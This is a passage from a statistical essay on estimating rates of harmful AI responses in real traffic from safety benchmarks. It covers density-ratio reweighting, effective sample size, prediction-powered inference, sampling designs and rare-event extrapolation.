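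An estimate can be right on average and still be wrong for most benchmark samples. Kimura and Hino cite experiments in which estimates of this kind consistently understated the true error, probably because the weights were skewed. Suppose that one kind of prompt makes up 1 in 10,000 benchmark prompts but 10% of traffic, so its density ratio is 1,000. A benchmark of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of them, and the estimate then leaves out a tenth of traffic. If the benchmark does contain one, the response to it counts as much as 1,000 responses of average weight.

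### Estimating the density ratio for text

If the analyst describes prompts by a few discrete features, they can estimate the density ratio by counting how often those features occur in the benchmark and in real traffic. For full text, the usual method is to train a classifier to distinguish the two sources.

1. Mix unlabelled prompts from traffic with benchmark prompts, and let $\rho$ be the share that comes from traffic.
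2. Train a classifier to output $c(x)$, the probability that prompt $x$ came from traffic.
3. Convert that probability into a ratio:

$$\hat r(x)=\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}$$

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. The odds that a prompt came from traffic are $\rho\,q(x)$ to $(1-\rho)\,b(x)$, so dividing by $\rho/(1-\rho)$ leaves $q(x)/b(x)$. If each source supplies the same number of prompts, a prompt with a 90% predicted probability of coming from traffic has a ratio of 9.

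*Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) describes this approach for audio, using logistic regression on embeddings to compare a labelled subset with a deployment pool. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) is closer to harm forecasting. It proposes predicting a language model's score on a new benchmark by reweighting its results on an old one. It estimates the ratio by modelling each benchmark's prompt distribution separately instead of training a classifier.

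The classifier method fails when the two sources are too easy to tell apart. Suppose the correct value of $c(x)$ is 0.99999 and the classifier outputs 0.999. Its log loss on that prompt is only 0.001 worse, so training hardly penalises the error, but the estimated ratio is 999 instead of 99,999. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call this the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. In their experiments, the problem appeared whenever the average log ratio between the two distributions, measured on samples from the first, exceeded about 20, which corresponds to a ratio of nearly 500 million.

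More data helps surprisingly little. Rhodes and colleagues tried to estimate the ratio between two bell curves, one a million times narrower than the other. The classifier had the right functional form and only one unknown parameter, but its estimate was still far off with 10,000 samples, and the error fell only linearly as the sample grew exponentially. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) gives an even simpler case with two bell curves of standard deviation 1, centred at $m$ and $-m$. The true log ratio is $2mx$, a line with slope $2m$. If the two samples don't overlap, a steeper slope always improves the logistic regression's fit, so the estimated slope is infinite. For $m = 3$ the right slope is 6, but samples of 100 from each curve fail to overlap at least three quarters of the time.

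Safety benchmarks and chat traffic are probably this easy to separate. In OpenAI's check of whether GPT-5.2 could recognise tests, the conversations it did not flag as tests made up about 95% of real traffic and almost none of the evaluations, so most real traffic would have a very large density ratio.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested the correction in such a case in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. They studied language models that grade answers and state a probability that each answer is correct. They fitted a curve to adjust these probabilities on one task, such as mathematics, and tested it on another, such as summarisation, across 448 combinations of grader and task pair. They reweighted the first task's examples using a classifier based on the words in each question. The classifier's median AUROC was 1.0, meaning perfect separation. After they capped the largest weights, the weights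 were almost identical, and the reweighted curve had the same average squared error as the unweighted one, 0.362. They trained each classifier on only 24 texts from one task and 16 from the other, so overfitting may explain part of the separation, although mathematics and summarisation are also easy to tell apart.

Rhodes and colleagues estimate the ratio more accurately by building a chain of intermediate datasets between the two sources, estimating the ratio for each neighbouring pair, and multiplying the results. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) proposes a single classifier with several classes instead, because each classifier in the chain is trained on intermediate samples but then applied to the original ones. Rhodes and colleagues had noticed this mismatch but did not find that it caused problems in their experiments. *Density Ratio Estimation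 with Conditional Probability Paths* (2025) reports further gains in accuracy on bell curves placed far apart. But *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) notes that its own estimator may still perform poorly when the two distributions barely overlap. Even a perfect estimator would not help much in that case, because the benchmark has almost no labelled responses to prompts like those in real traffic.

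Estimating the ratio from prompt features is more promising than estimating it from the full text. If the features are topic and length, a benchmark question about fraud and a user's question about fraud can count as the same kind of prompt, which keeps the ratio moderate. This works only if the chance of harm given topic and length is the same in the benchmark and in real traffic, which is doubtful when testers selected the benchmark prompts because models had failed on them. Adding features makes that assumption more believable but reduces the overlap between the benchmark and real traffic. There may be no set of features that satisfies the assumption and leaves enough overlap.

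The analyst can test the estimated ratios by checking whether the weighted benchmark matches traffic on every measured feature. If 3% of traffic is in Hindi, about 3% of the weighted benchmark should be too. Kimura and Hino describe methods that choose the ratios to produce this match directly. A clear mismatch shows that the ratios are wrong, though they can also be wrong when the features match.

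### The cost in sample size

Unequal weights make estimates noisier. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i r(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i r(x_i)^2}$$

which is roughly the number of equally weighted responses that would give the same precision. Suppose plain prompts are 5% of a benchmark and 99% of traffic. Their density ratio is 0.99/0.05, or 19.8, and the ratio for adversarial prompts is 0.01/0.95, or about 0.0105. The average ratio over the benchmark is 1 and the average squared ratio is 19.6, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ is $n/19.6$. A benchmark of 10,000 responses is worth about 510, hardly more than the 500 plain prompts it contains.

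Rare harms make the imbalance worse. At the earlier example's harm rates of 0.2% for plain prompts and 20% for adversarial ones, this benchmark will have about one harmful response to a plain prompt and 1,900 to adversarial prompts. After reweighting, that single response counts as much as the 1,900 combined, even though there could easily have been zero or three such responses by chance.

One way to reduce the noise is to weaken the correction. Kimura and Hino describe two versions. The first raises the ratio to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, so that $\lambda = 0$ means no reweighting and $\lambda = 1$ means full reweighting. The second uses the relative ratio $q/\big((1-\lambda)b+\lambda q\big)$, which can never exceed $1/\lambda$. For the same benchmark of 10,000 responses, they give:

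| Weighting | Plain prompts' share of total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 10,000 |
| Ratio to the power 0.5 | 70% | 1,024 |
| Relative ratio, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 83% | 728 |
| Full ratio | 99% | 510 |

Halving the exponent doubles the effective sample, but adversarial prompts then have 30% of the weight when they should have 1%.

The effective sample size is not a reliable way to detect poor overlap. In Afrin and Shihab's comparisons, its median was a seemingly ideal 23.9 out of 24, but only because the capped weights were nearly equal. *Beyond IPS* (2026), which applies the method to online advertising, notes more generally that the measure is only as reliable as the classifier's probabilities and features.

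Labelling more plain prompts is better than any adjustment to the weights. If half of the benchmark were plain, the effective sample size would be 51% of the nominal one instead of 5%. A developer could also label some real traffic and fit to it directly. Afrin and Shihab found that a correction curve fitted to 16 labelled answers from the new task made the probabilities worse in 12% of cases, compared with 34% for the same type of curve fitted to another task. But the graders' mistakes in that study were common, whereas 16 responses from real traffic would almost certainly include no harmful ones at GPT-5.4's production rate for hate content.

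### Do prompt-dependent weights need the correction?

Yao and colleagues argue that hierarchical stacking, their partially pooled form of prompt-dependent weights, is immune to covariate shift and needs no reweighting. To see why, write the expected score on the benchmark as a sum over kinds of prompt:

$$\sum_x b(x)\,S_x\big(w(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the set of features that the weights depend on, and $S_x$ is the expected log score on prompts with those features. If the analyst can choose $w(x)$ separately for every $x$, the best choice maximises each $S_x$. Multiplying $S_x$ by $b(x)$ or $q(x)$ does not change which weight maximises it, so the best weights are the same for the benchmark and traffic. In the example with two kinds of prompt, the best weight on B was 0 for plain prompts and 1 for adversarial prompts, whatever the mix.

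Yao and colleagues make the claim under three conditions. Every value of the weighting features that occurs in traffic must also occur in the benchmark. The probability of each outcome given all the inputs must be the same in both, and so must the distribution of the other inputs given the weighting features.

The condition on other inputs is easy to violate. Suppose the weights depend only on conversation length, and half of the short benchmark prompts are adversarial, compared with 1% of short prompts in traffic. The weights are then the same for all short conversations. With the candidates from the two-kind example, the forecast for short conversations in traffic would again be about eight times too high.

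Even when all the conditions hold, the argument requires a weight function flexible enough to match the best weights at every kind of prompt. Suppose the weights depend on a severity rating of 0, 1 or 2, and the best weights on candidate B are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1. (The middle level might differ because models reliably refuse the most blatant requests.) If the log-odds of the weight are modeled as a straight line in severity, the line cannot match all three weights. If almost all the benchmark prompts have severity 1 or 2, the fitted line passes very close to those two points and gives a weight of 0.999 at severity 0. Suppose that at severity 0, A forecasts 1 harmful response per 100,000 and B forecasts 50. The combined forecast is then about 50 per 100,000, while the best weights would give about 6. This error affects most of the real traffic.

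Reweighting would help in this case because it would make the line fit best at severity 0. Afrin and Shihab tested the general principle with graders' real scores and simulated outcomes. When their correction curve could not fit the shape of the true relationship and the two mixes differed strongly, reweighting reduced the average squared error in the new mix from 0.324 to 0.256. When the shift was mild and the relationship came from the graders' real records, reweighting barely changed the error, from 0.232 to 0.231. Reweighting therefore helps most when the fitted function is too simple.

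Partial pooling also makes the weights depend on the benchmark's mix of prompts, because the average weight comes mainly from groups with many harmful responses, and in a safety benchmark those are the adversarial groups. Suppose the weight on B estimated from the plain prompts alone is 0.02, with a standard error of 2 on the log-odds scale. If the average weight across groups is 0.73 and the spread between groups is 1 on the same scale, the pooled weight for plain prompts is about 0.5. With the candidates from the two-kind example, this raises the forecast for plain prompts from 0.28% to 2.1%.

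Yao and colleagues show that the pull on a group shrinks in proportion to $1/n_j$, where $n_j$ is the number of observations in the group. So if the weight function is flexible enough, the immunity holds approximately in large samples. For rare harms, a sample is large only if it contains many harmful responses in every group that matters in traffic. A benchmark of hard prompts doesn't have that many in every group.

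The immunity also applies only to the weights. If a candidate forecast comes from a regression on benchmark results, that regression still balances its errors across the benchmark's mix of prompts. Yao and colleagues note that models usually predict better where they had more training data nearby, which is partly why they let the weights depend on how far an input lies above or below the median. A developer could apply the same idea by including the classifier's estimate of the density ratio among the prompt features, so that the weights can vary with how closely a prompt resembles the benchmark.

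Yao and colleagues tested their claim on a small regression problem with one input, using hierarchical stacking to combine two approximate fits to the same data. The training inputs followed a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while the test inputs were spread evenly from −3 to 3. Stacking predicted about as well as exact Bayesian inference near the centre and better in the tails, where training data were scarce. This is encouraging because exact inference used what was effectively the true model. But the shift between training and test inputs was moderate, with a density ratio of at most 38, and the outcome was continuous. Results from one such dataset are weak evidence of how well stacking would work for prompts with many features and rare harms.

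For areas with no data, Yao and colleagues suggest, but do not test, leaving out a whole group, such as a language, when computing each $\pi_{ik}$. The weights then favour candidates that predict well in languages they were not fitted on.

A developer can fit the prompt-dependent weights both with and without the density ratio. If the weight function is adequate and pooling is mild, the two fits should agree apart from noise. A large difference suggests that the function is too simple or the pooling too strong, and the reweighted fit is then safer for traffic. In the reweighted fit, it seems sensible to scale the ratios to sum to $n_{\text{eff}}$, because scaling them to sum to $n$ would overstate how informative the data are and lead to too little pooling.

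### Averaging over strengths of correction

The best reweighting strength depends on things the analyst does not know, such as how noisy the outcomes are and how badly the model fits. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, average fits made at different strengths instead of choosing one. They weight each observation by the estimated $r(x)^\lambda$ and fit the same linear regression for each of $\lambda = 0, 0.1, \dots, 1$.

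The difficulty is choosing the averaging weights without any labels from the target population. Let $\hat g_1(x)$ be the prediction from full reweighting and $\hat g_w(x)$ the averaged prediction. The criterion to minimise is equivalent to

$$C(w)=\underset{\text{traffic}}{\text{mean}}\big(\hat g_w(x)-\hat g_1(x)\big)^2+\phi\;\underset{\text{traffic}}{\text{mean}}\;\widehat{\text{Cov}}\big(\hat g_w(x),\hat g_1(x)\big)$$

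Full reweighting is noisy but approximately unbiased, so distance from it measures bias. The first term alone would always favour full reweighting, where the distance is zero. The second term corrects for this by penalising combinations that share full reweighting's noise. With $\phi = 2$, the criterion estimates the squared error in the target population, apart from a constant. A larger value, such as $\phi = \log n$, favours weaker reweighting. Both terms need only unlabelled target inputs and an estimate of the noise.

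Zhang and colleagues prove that the method is asymptotically optimal in the target population:

$$\frac{L_q(\hat w)}{\min_w L_q(w)}\to 1\quad\text{in probability}$$

where $L_q$ is the expected squared distance from the true mean over the target inputs. The guarantees for stacking in earlier sections concern the distribution that the labels came from, so this is a real advance. Its main assumptions are:

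- The density ratio is bounded.
- The model is a linear regression with a fixed number of inputs, and the noise has the same variance everywhere.
- The linear model is wrong, and the error of the best average does not shrink to zero too quickly.
- The largest error in the estimated density ratios, over all labelled observations and exponents, is negligible compared with the error of the best average.

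If the linear model is right, reweighting only adds noise, so unweighted regression is the best choice. Zhang and colleagues prove that in this case the averaging weights concentrate near $\lambda = 0$, provided that $\phi$ grows with the sample and some further conditions hold. As in the immunity argument, a function that can be right everywhere does not need the correction.

Their main simulation has six inputs and a true relationship with cubic and interaction terms that the linear model omits. They used 50 to 200 labelled observations, 1,000 unlabelled ones, and 1,000 repetitions of each setting. Under the stronger of two shifts, the effective sample size with the true ratios would be about 9% of the nominal sample size. Averaging with $\phi = \log n$ stayed competitive throughout. Unweighted regression did especially well with small samples and noisy outcomes, and stronger reweighting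 became more useful as the noise fell. Harm labels are extremely noisy, because even a perfect forecast of the probability of harm leaves most of the variation in outcomes unexplained.

They also predicted 2024 US birth weights from labelled 2016 records, using facts about the mother, the pregnancy and the infant. The table shows each method's squared error minus that of the best method in the same repetition, averaged over 1,000 repetitions, in hundredths of a squared kilogram.

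| Labelled births | Average over strengths ($\phi = \log n$) | One strength, chosen by weighted cross-validation | No reweighting | Full reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.42 |
| 100 | 0.217 | 0.234 | 0.261 | 0.349 |
| 150 | 0.077 | 0.105 | 0.113 | 0.183 |
| 200 | 0.051 | 0.070 | 0.088 | 0.099 |

Averaging was best at every sample size, and full reweighting was worse than no reweighting, but the differences were small. With 200 births, averaging improved on no reweighting by as much as removing an independent error of about 19 grams from each prediction would.

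The theorem does not cover harm forecasting, for several reasons. It assumes equal noise, but the variance of a yes-or-no outcome depends on its probability and is about 80 times as large for a 20% chance of harm as for a 0.2% chance. It applies to squared error, not the log score. Its candidates are versions of one regression that differ only in the strength of reweighting, whereas a developer wants to combine different evaluations with weights that depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues list other loss functions and more flexible prediction methods as future work.

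A developer could still use the idea by fitting the stacking weights at several values of $\lambda$ and averaging the resulting forecasts. The criterion above would need a new derivation for the log score. Until one exists, the natural substitute is the fully reweighted held-out score, which is noisy for the reasons given earlier.

### How far a benchmark guarantee carries over

There is a simple way to connect guarantees about the benchmark to traffic. Suppose the density ratio never exceeds $C$, and the true chance of harm $h(x)$ is the same in both places. For any combined forecast $p(x)$, including one with prompt-dependent weights, the importance-weighting identity gives

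$$E_q\big[(p-h)^2\big]=E_b\big[r\,(p-h)^2\big]\le C\,E_b\big[(p-h)^2\big]$$

Squared error against the true probability therefore grows at most $C$-fold. This argument requires only that squared error is never negative. The expected log score lost by forecasting $p$ instead of $h$ is also never negative, so the same bound applies to it.

If the forecast's error on the benchmark shrinks to zero as the sample grows, its error in traffic must too. But a forecast can be nearly the best in its class on the benchmark and far from the best in traffic, as the constant weight of 0.774 showed. To get a guarantee relative to the best combination for traffic, the analyst has to fit the reweighted objective. If the density ratio is known, the finite-grid guarantee for constant weights should then apply to traffic, because a bounded ratio times a bounded loss is still bounded. However, the remainder could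 be up to about $C$ times as large, and it was already too large for the guarantee to be useful for rare harms under squared error.

The bound is also weak for rare harms. The error in the forecast harm rate is at most the square root of the average squared error in traffic. In the benchmark with 5% plain prompts, $C$ is 19.8, so guaranteeing a forecast within 10 per 100,000 of the true harm rate would require a typical error on the benchmark of at most about 2.2 per 100,000, even though 19% of the responses there are harmful. No realistic benchmark could establish that the error is that small.

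The actual error may be far below the bound, which is reached only when all of the error falls on the prompts with the highest ratio. With the constant weight of 0.774, the average squared error is 14% lower on traffic than on the benchmark, although the bound is almost twice the benchmark error. Even so, that weight gives a harm rate about eight times too high.

If some kind of prompt in traffic never occurs in the benchmark, $C$ is infinite and the bound gives no information. The developer can still apply the bound to the traffic that the benchmark covers and treat the rest separately. Without further assumptions, the harm rate on the uncovered traffic could be anything from 0 to 100%. If 0.1% of traffic is uncovered, the overall rate is uncertain by up to 100 per 100,000, more than twice GPT-5.4's production rate for hate content.

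All of these results also require $h(x)$ to be the same on the benchmark and in traffic, and we cannot confirm this from unlabelled traffic. Afrin and Shihab prove this with an example in which every prompt in the new setting looks the same, and the chance of the outcome is 25% in one possible world and 75% in another. An analyst with labels only from the old setting sees identical data in both worlds and so must give the same forecast, which is wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

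## Computing the rate and its uncertainty when harms are rare

Once a developer has fitted the weights, they can forecast the chance of harm for any prompt and average these forecasts over traffic to get the harm rate. Estimating how far off that average might be is much harder, because most labelled responses carry almost no information about rare harms.

### From forecasts to one rate

The simplest method is to take $N$ unlabelled prompts $\tilde x_i$ from recent traffic and average the stacked forecasts:

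$$\hat R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p(\tilde x_i)$$

No responses need grading, so $N$ can be large. In the invented table of coding, advice and provocation prompts, where the harm rate is 4.9 per 100,000, a sample of 100,000 prompts gives a standard error of 0.2 per 100,000. Counting harmful responses to the same prompts would give a standard error of 2.2 per 100,000. But the standard error of 0.2 reflects only the variation from sampling prompts, and any error in the forecasts directly causes error in $\hat R$.

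The developer can also average over groups of prompts, such as short English conversations about health:

$$\hat R=\sum_{j}\frac{N_j}{N}\,\hat\theta_j$$

Here $N_j/N$ is the group's share of traffic and $\hat\theta_j$ is its forecast harm rate. This version suits outside auditors, because a developer could publish a table of traffic shares without releasing any conversations.

Survey statisticians use the same formula to correct for unrepresentative samples. In multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), they fit a partially pooled regression to the survey, predict the answer for every combination of traits such as age and state, and weight the predictions by census counts. Pollsters have used it to forecast an American election from a survey of Xbox players. *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2020) gives an approximation that shows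 what the pooling does:

$$\hat\theta_j\approx\frac{\bar y_j+\delta_j\,\bar y}{1+\delta_j},\qquad \delta_j=\frac{\sigma_j^2}{n_j\,\sigma_\theta^2}$$

As with pooled stacking weights, the estimate for a group with few observations $n_j$ moves furthest from the group's own average $\bar y_j$ towards the sample average $\bar y$, especially when groups differ little from one another (small $\sigma_\theta^2$). On a safety benchmark, even slight pooling can distort the estimate for a group with a low harm rate. If 0.2% of responses to plain prompts are harmful, compared with 10.1% in the whole benchmark, giving the sample average a weight of $\delta_j = 0.01$ raises the estimate for plain prompts to 0.30%.

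MRP also assumes that, within a group, whether a person is in the sample is unrelated to their answer. *Post-stratified importance sampling* (2026) notes that this assumption cannot be tested with the data. In harm forecasting, the assumption is false whenever testers chose prompts because models had failed on them.

### The best score and the best average

Stacking sets the weights to forecast individual responses well, which may not give the accurate average the developer wants. Kennedy, Vehtari and Gelman (2023), in *Model validation for aggregate inferences in out-of-sample prediction*, give an example with two people whose true values are both 0. One model predicts 0 and 1, and the other predicts −2 and 2. The first has the smaller mean squared error, 0.5 against 4, but its average is wrong by 0.5, while the second model's average is exactly right.

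Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) found that this matters in practice in a study of cross-validation for MRP. They simulated populations of 10,000 people, drew unrepresentative samples of 1,000, and fitted 15 regressions to each sample. Two traits strongly predicted the outcome, and one of them also strongly affected who entered the sample. Models that included this trait but left out the other predicted the population average almost as well as the full model. Models that included only the other of these two traits had slightly better cross-validated log scores, even though they were clearly worse at predicting the population average.

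A perfect ranking would give a correlation near −1 between a model's log score and its actual error. Kuh and colleagues found a correlation of −0.98 for error in individual predictions in the sample, but only −0.53 for error in the population average. Weighting the score to match the population improved the latter to −0.69, so reweighting for traffic would probably not remove the problem. The score still identified the best and worst models correctly. Kuh and colleagues suspect that the log score itself is the cause and warn that stacking may have the same problem, though they did not test it.

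The conflict disappears if the combined forecast can match the true chance of harm for every kind of prompt, which is another argument for prompt-dependent weights. When it cannot, Kennedy and colleagues propose scoring the average directly. They predict each group from a model fitted without it, and compute

$$\Big[\sum_j\frac{N_j}{N}\big(\hat\theta_j-\bar y_j\big)\Big]^2$$

The score squares the sum instead of each term, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. In simulations, it ranked the models correctly but greatly understated the size of the errors.

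Fitting weights by this score alone would be risky. In the example with plain and adversarial prompts, a constant weight of 0.038 gives the right average for traffic but misjudges both kinds of prompt, so a small change in the traffic mix would make that average wrong. It is safer to use the score only to choose between sets of weights with similar log scores. Even then, the observed rates $\bar y_j$ have to be precise. If plain prompts are 99% of traffic and the benchmark contains 500 of them, their observed harm rate has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, as large as the rate itself.

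### How little the labels reveal

The log score has the same difficulty with 500 plain prompts. If the true rate is 0.2%, a forecast of $f$ has an expected total score of

$$500\,\big[0.002\log f+0.998\log(1-f)\big]$$

This is −7.2 for a forecast of 0.2%, −7.5 for 0.4% and −23.6 for 4%. The gap of 16 between the first and last would nearly always show up in the data, but the gap of 0.3 between the first two would not, even though the choice between them moves the forecast for traffic from 0.40% to 0.60%.

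The actual gap depends on how many of the 500 responses are harmful. If none are, the correct forecast leads by 1.0. With one harmful response it leads by 0.3, and with two it trails by 0.4. There is a 26% chance of two or more harmful responses, in which case the wrong forecast scores higher. If these were two candidates, the prior would largely determine their weights.

More generally, suppose the labelled sample should contain $m$ harmful responses on average and a forecast is $c$ times the true rate. For rare harms, the expected loss in log score is approximately

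$$m\,(c-1-\log c)$$

A forecast of twice the true rate scores 0.31 units lower than a correct forecast, on average, for each expected harmful response, and a forecast of half the true rate scores 0.19 lower. For the correct forecast to lead the doubled one by an average of 3 units (odds of about 20 to 1), the sample needs about ten harmful responses. At GPT-5.4's production rates, that means grading roughly 25,000 ordinary turns for hate and 260,000 for self-harm. If the sample is meant to test the weights for plain prompts, harmful responses to adversarial prompts don't count towards the ten.

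### Building an interval

Because the weights are so uncertain, a single number for the harm rate would be misleading. A developer can build an interval by repeating the whole calculation many times, each time with slightly different data:

1. Resample the benchmark requests with replacement, keeping all rewordings of a request together, and refit the candidates and weights. With hierarchical stacking, a random draw from the posterior can represent the uncertainty in the weights.
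2. Resample the traffic prompts, taking whole conversations at a time.
3. If the target is the true harm rate, draw the grader's detection and false-alarm rates from the range that its validation labels allow, and correct for them.
4. Compute the harm rate.

After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In the third step, the validation labels should come from traffic. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a Pinterest system that estimates daily the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. They measure their grader's errors on a subsample drawn the same way as the main sample, because a validation set chosen for convenience can misstate the error rates when some content is harder to label.

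Keeping each conversation whole also matters when computing the uncertainty. In *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, Broska and Howes (2026) analysed which politicians appeared in television news, where neighbouring images resemble one another. The 95% intervals computed as if the images were independent contained the true value less than 60% of the time.

Resampling fails if a group contains no harmful responses, because every resample will contain none either and the interval for that group will have no width. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against resampling-based intervals for any evaluation with fewer than 100 items. The usual remedy for zero counts is Jeffreys smoothing. If $K$ of $N$ responses are harmful, the rate follows the distribution

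$$\text{Beta}\big(K+\tfrac12,\;N-K+\tfrac12\big)$$

whose mean, $(K+\tfrac12)/(N+1)$, is the adjusted rate that Williams and colleagues used when fitting test scores to production rates. For 0 harmful responses in 500, the estimate is 0.10% and the 95% interval runs from almost zero to 0.50%. For 1 in 500 it runs from 0.02% to 0.93%. In the first step above, the developer can draw a rate for the group from this distribution, generate new labels at that rate, and then refit the weights.

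Jeffreys smoothing adds half a response to the harmful count, which can outweigh the harms observed if the developer smooths many small groups separately. Suppose traffic divides equally into 100 groups, each with 500 graded responses, and none of the 50,000 responses is harmful. Smoothing each group gives a total rate of 100 per 100,000. Combining the groups first and smoothing once gives 1 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues used unsmoothed counts for their main hypothesis tests.

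The interval will still be too narrow, for two reasons. First, every repetition uses the same candidate forecasts or refits of them, so if all the candidates are too low for some kind of prompt, the whole interval may be too low. Second, resampling past traffic does not account for future changes in traffic. Williams and colleagues measured the error from such changes by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and from GPT-5.2's. Switching between the two sets changed each category's rate by at most a factor of about 2.5, which is still a large error to leave out of the interval.

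### Correcting the forecast with graded traffic

A graded random sample of the new model's responses to real traffic can reveal errors that the benchmark hides. Before release, the responses can come from replayed conversations. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine such a sample with forecasts for many ungraded prompts:

$$\hat R_{PP}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}p(\tilde x_i)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-p(x_i)\big)$$

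The first term is the average forecast. The second measures how far the forecasts were off on the $n$ graded responses, and adds the difference. On average the result is correct however bad the forecasts are, and its 95% interval is

$$\hat R_{PP}\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{y-p}}{n}+\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{p}}{N}}$$

where the two variances are those of the forecast errors and of the forecasts.

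For example, suppose the forecasts average 25 harmful responses per 100,000 over a million prompts. The developer grades 50,000 responses and finds 20 harmful ones, or 40 per 100,000, while the forecasts for those prompts average 26. The correction is 40 − 26 = 14, so the estimate is 25 + 14 = 39 per 100,000, give or take 18. The forecast seems to have been too low, but 25 is still within the margin of error.

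As *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out, the labels used for the correction must be held out from the fitting, as they must when choosing stacking weights. In a simulation with 200 labels, *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that 95% intervals contained the true value only 87.1% of the time when the same labels were used for fitting and correction, and 94.0% of the time when each label was predicted from a fit to other labels.

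When harms are rare, the forecasts narrow the interval very little compared with just counting harmful responses in the graded sample. A tuned version of the method multiplies the forecasts by a constant $\lambda$ chosen to minimise the variance. When there are far more ungraded prompts than graded ones, and the responses are independent, the formulas from Broska and Howes imply that the variance is a fraction $\rho^2$ lower than with counting alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between forecasts and labels. This correlation is tiny for rare harms, because even a perfect forecast of each prompt's risk cannot identify which of 50,000 low-risk prompts will get a harmful response. The table gives calculations for examples used earlier.

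| Predictor of the label | $\rho^2$ | Interval narrower by |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast, coding/advice/provocation example | 0.008 | 0.4% |
| Perfect forecast, plain/adversarial example | 0.10 | 5% |
| Model grader that wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 | 0.14 | 7% |
| Model grader that wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 | 0.81 | 56% |

The last two rows use a model grader's verdicts on many responses to predict the labels that people would assign, when 10 in 100,000 responses are harmful and the grader flags 90% of those. A grader can do much better than a forecast because it evaluates the response itself. Arawjo suggests that $\rho^2$ should be at least 0.4 for a model grader to be worth using in this way. No forecast in these examples meets that threshold, and a developer with a large random sample of graded traffic would lose little by ignoring the stacked forecasts and counting the harmful responses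 in the sample.

Prediction-powered inference can also give absurd answers when the sample is small. If the true rate is 39 per 100,000 and the developer grades only 5,000 responses, there is a 14% chance that none is harmful. In the example above, the estimate would then be 25 − 26, or −1 per 100,000, with a very narrow interval around it. A Bayesian estimate avoids this. The developer could treat the forecast of 25 as if it came from 4 harmful responses in 16,000, which implies a standard deviation of half the forecast. Adding the 0 harmful responses in 5,000 gives 4 in 21,000, or 19 per 100,000. However, the Bayesian estimate is not guaranteed to be right on average, because it depends on how much the developer trusted the forecast.

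### Choosing which responses to grade

Forecasts can help more by guiding which responses the developer grades. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) points out that grading more of the items that a classifier considers risky can narrow the interval for the same number of labels. The developer then divides each label's contribution by the item's chance of selection, so that oversampled items don't inflate the rate. Dobi and colleagues do this at Pinterest, sampling items in proportion to their views and a risk score, with a minimum so that every item has some chance of selection.

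In the coding, advice and provocation example, the best plan would assign 65% of the labels to coding and homework, 32% to advice and 3% to provocations. Provocations' share of the labels would be 32 times their share of traffic. This plan would give the same precision as a simple random sample about 2.5 times as large. Most labels would still go to coding and homework because those prompts are 90% of traffic, so even a small error in their harm rate matters.

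The danger is that the forecast assigns a low risk to prompts that lead to harm. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, tested several methods on 142,404 credit-card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. They could label 2.5% of the transactions, and a random sample of that size would contain fewer than six frauds on average. Intervals from random sampling, with or without predictions, contained the true fraud rate 92.1% of the time. Intervals from three methods that used predictions to choose what to label contained it only 63–82% of the time, although all three reserved half of the selection probability for random choice.

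Thirty-nine of the frauds had a predicted probability below 1%. Wu and colleagues suspect that samples that missed these cases produced estimates that were too low and intervals that were too narrow. Harmful responses to innocent-looking prompts could cause the same failure in a harm forecast. At a comparable harm rate and number of labels, a random sample would be safer, even though it is less efficient in theory.

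### Harms too rare for any sample

If a harm occurs once in 100 million responses, a sample of practical size will probably not contain it. The developer can instead split the rate into two factors and estimate each separately. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 asks for help with a particular weapon, and the model gives harmful help in response to one such request in 10,000. The developer can estimate the first factor by running a classifier on unlabelled traffic, since a million prompts would contain about 100 such requests. Estimating the second requires the chance of harm for individual requests, and measuring that by repeated sampling would take a very large number of responses.

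The importance sampling method of Angell and colleagues draws responses from an unsafe version of the model and reweights them. Across their tests, it matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But their comparison left out requests for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful response, so it did not check the method on the rarest harms. The tests also covered only single-turn requests to small models that do not reason before answering.

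An average over a few hundred requests can miss most of the risk. Suppose one request in 1,000 is worded so that the model helps half the time, while each of the others has a one in 10,000 chance of getting help. The unusual requests then account for five sixths of the harm, but a test with 300 requests has a 74% chance of including none of them.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest requests in a test to the riskier ones that would appear in a larger sample. Let $Q(n)$ be the harm probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that for large $n$

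$$-\log Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$$

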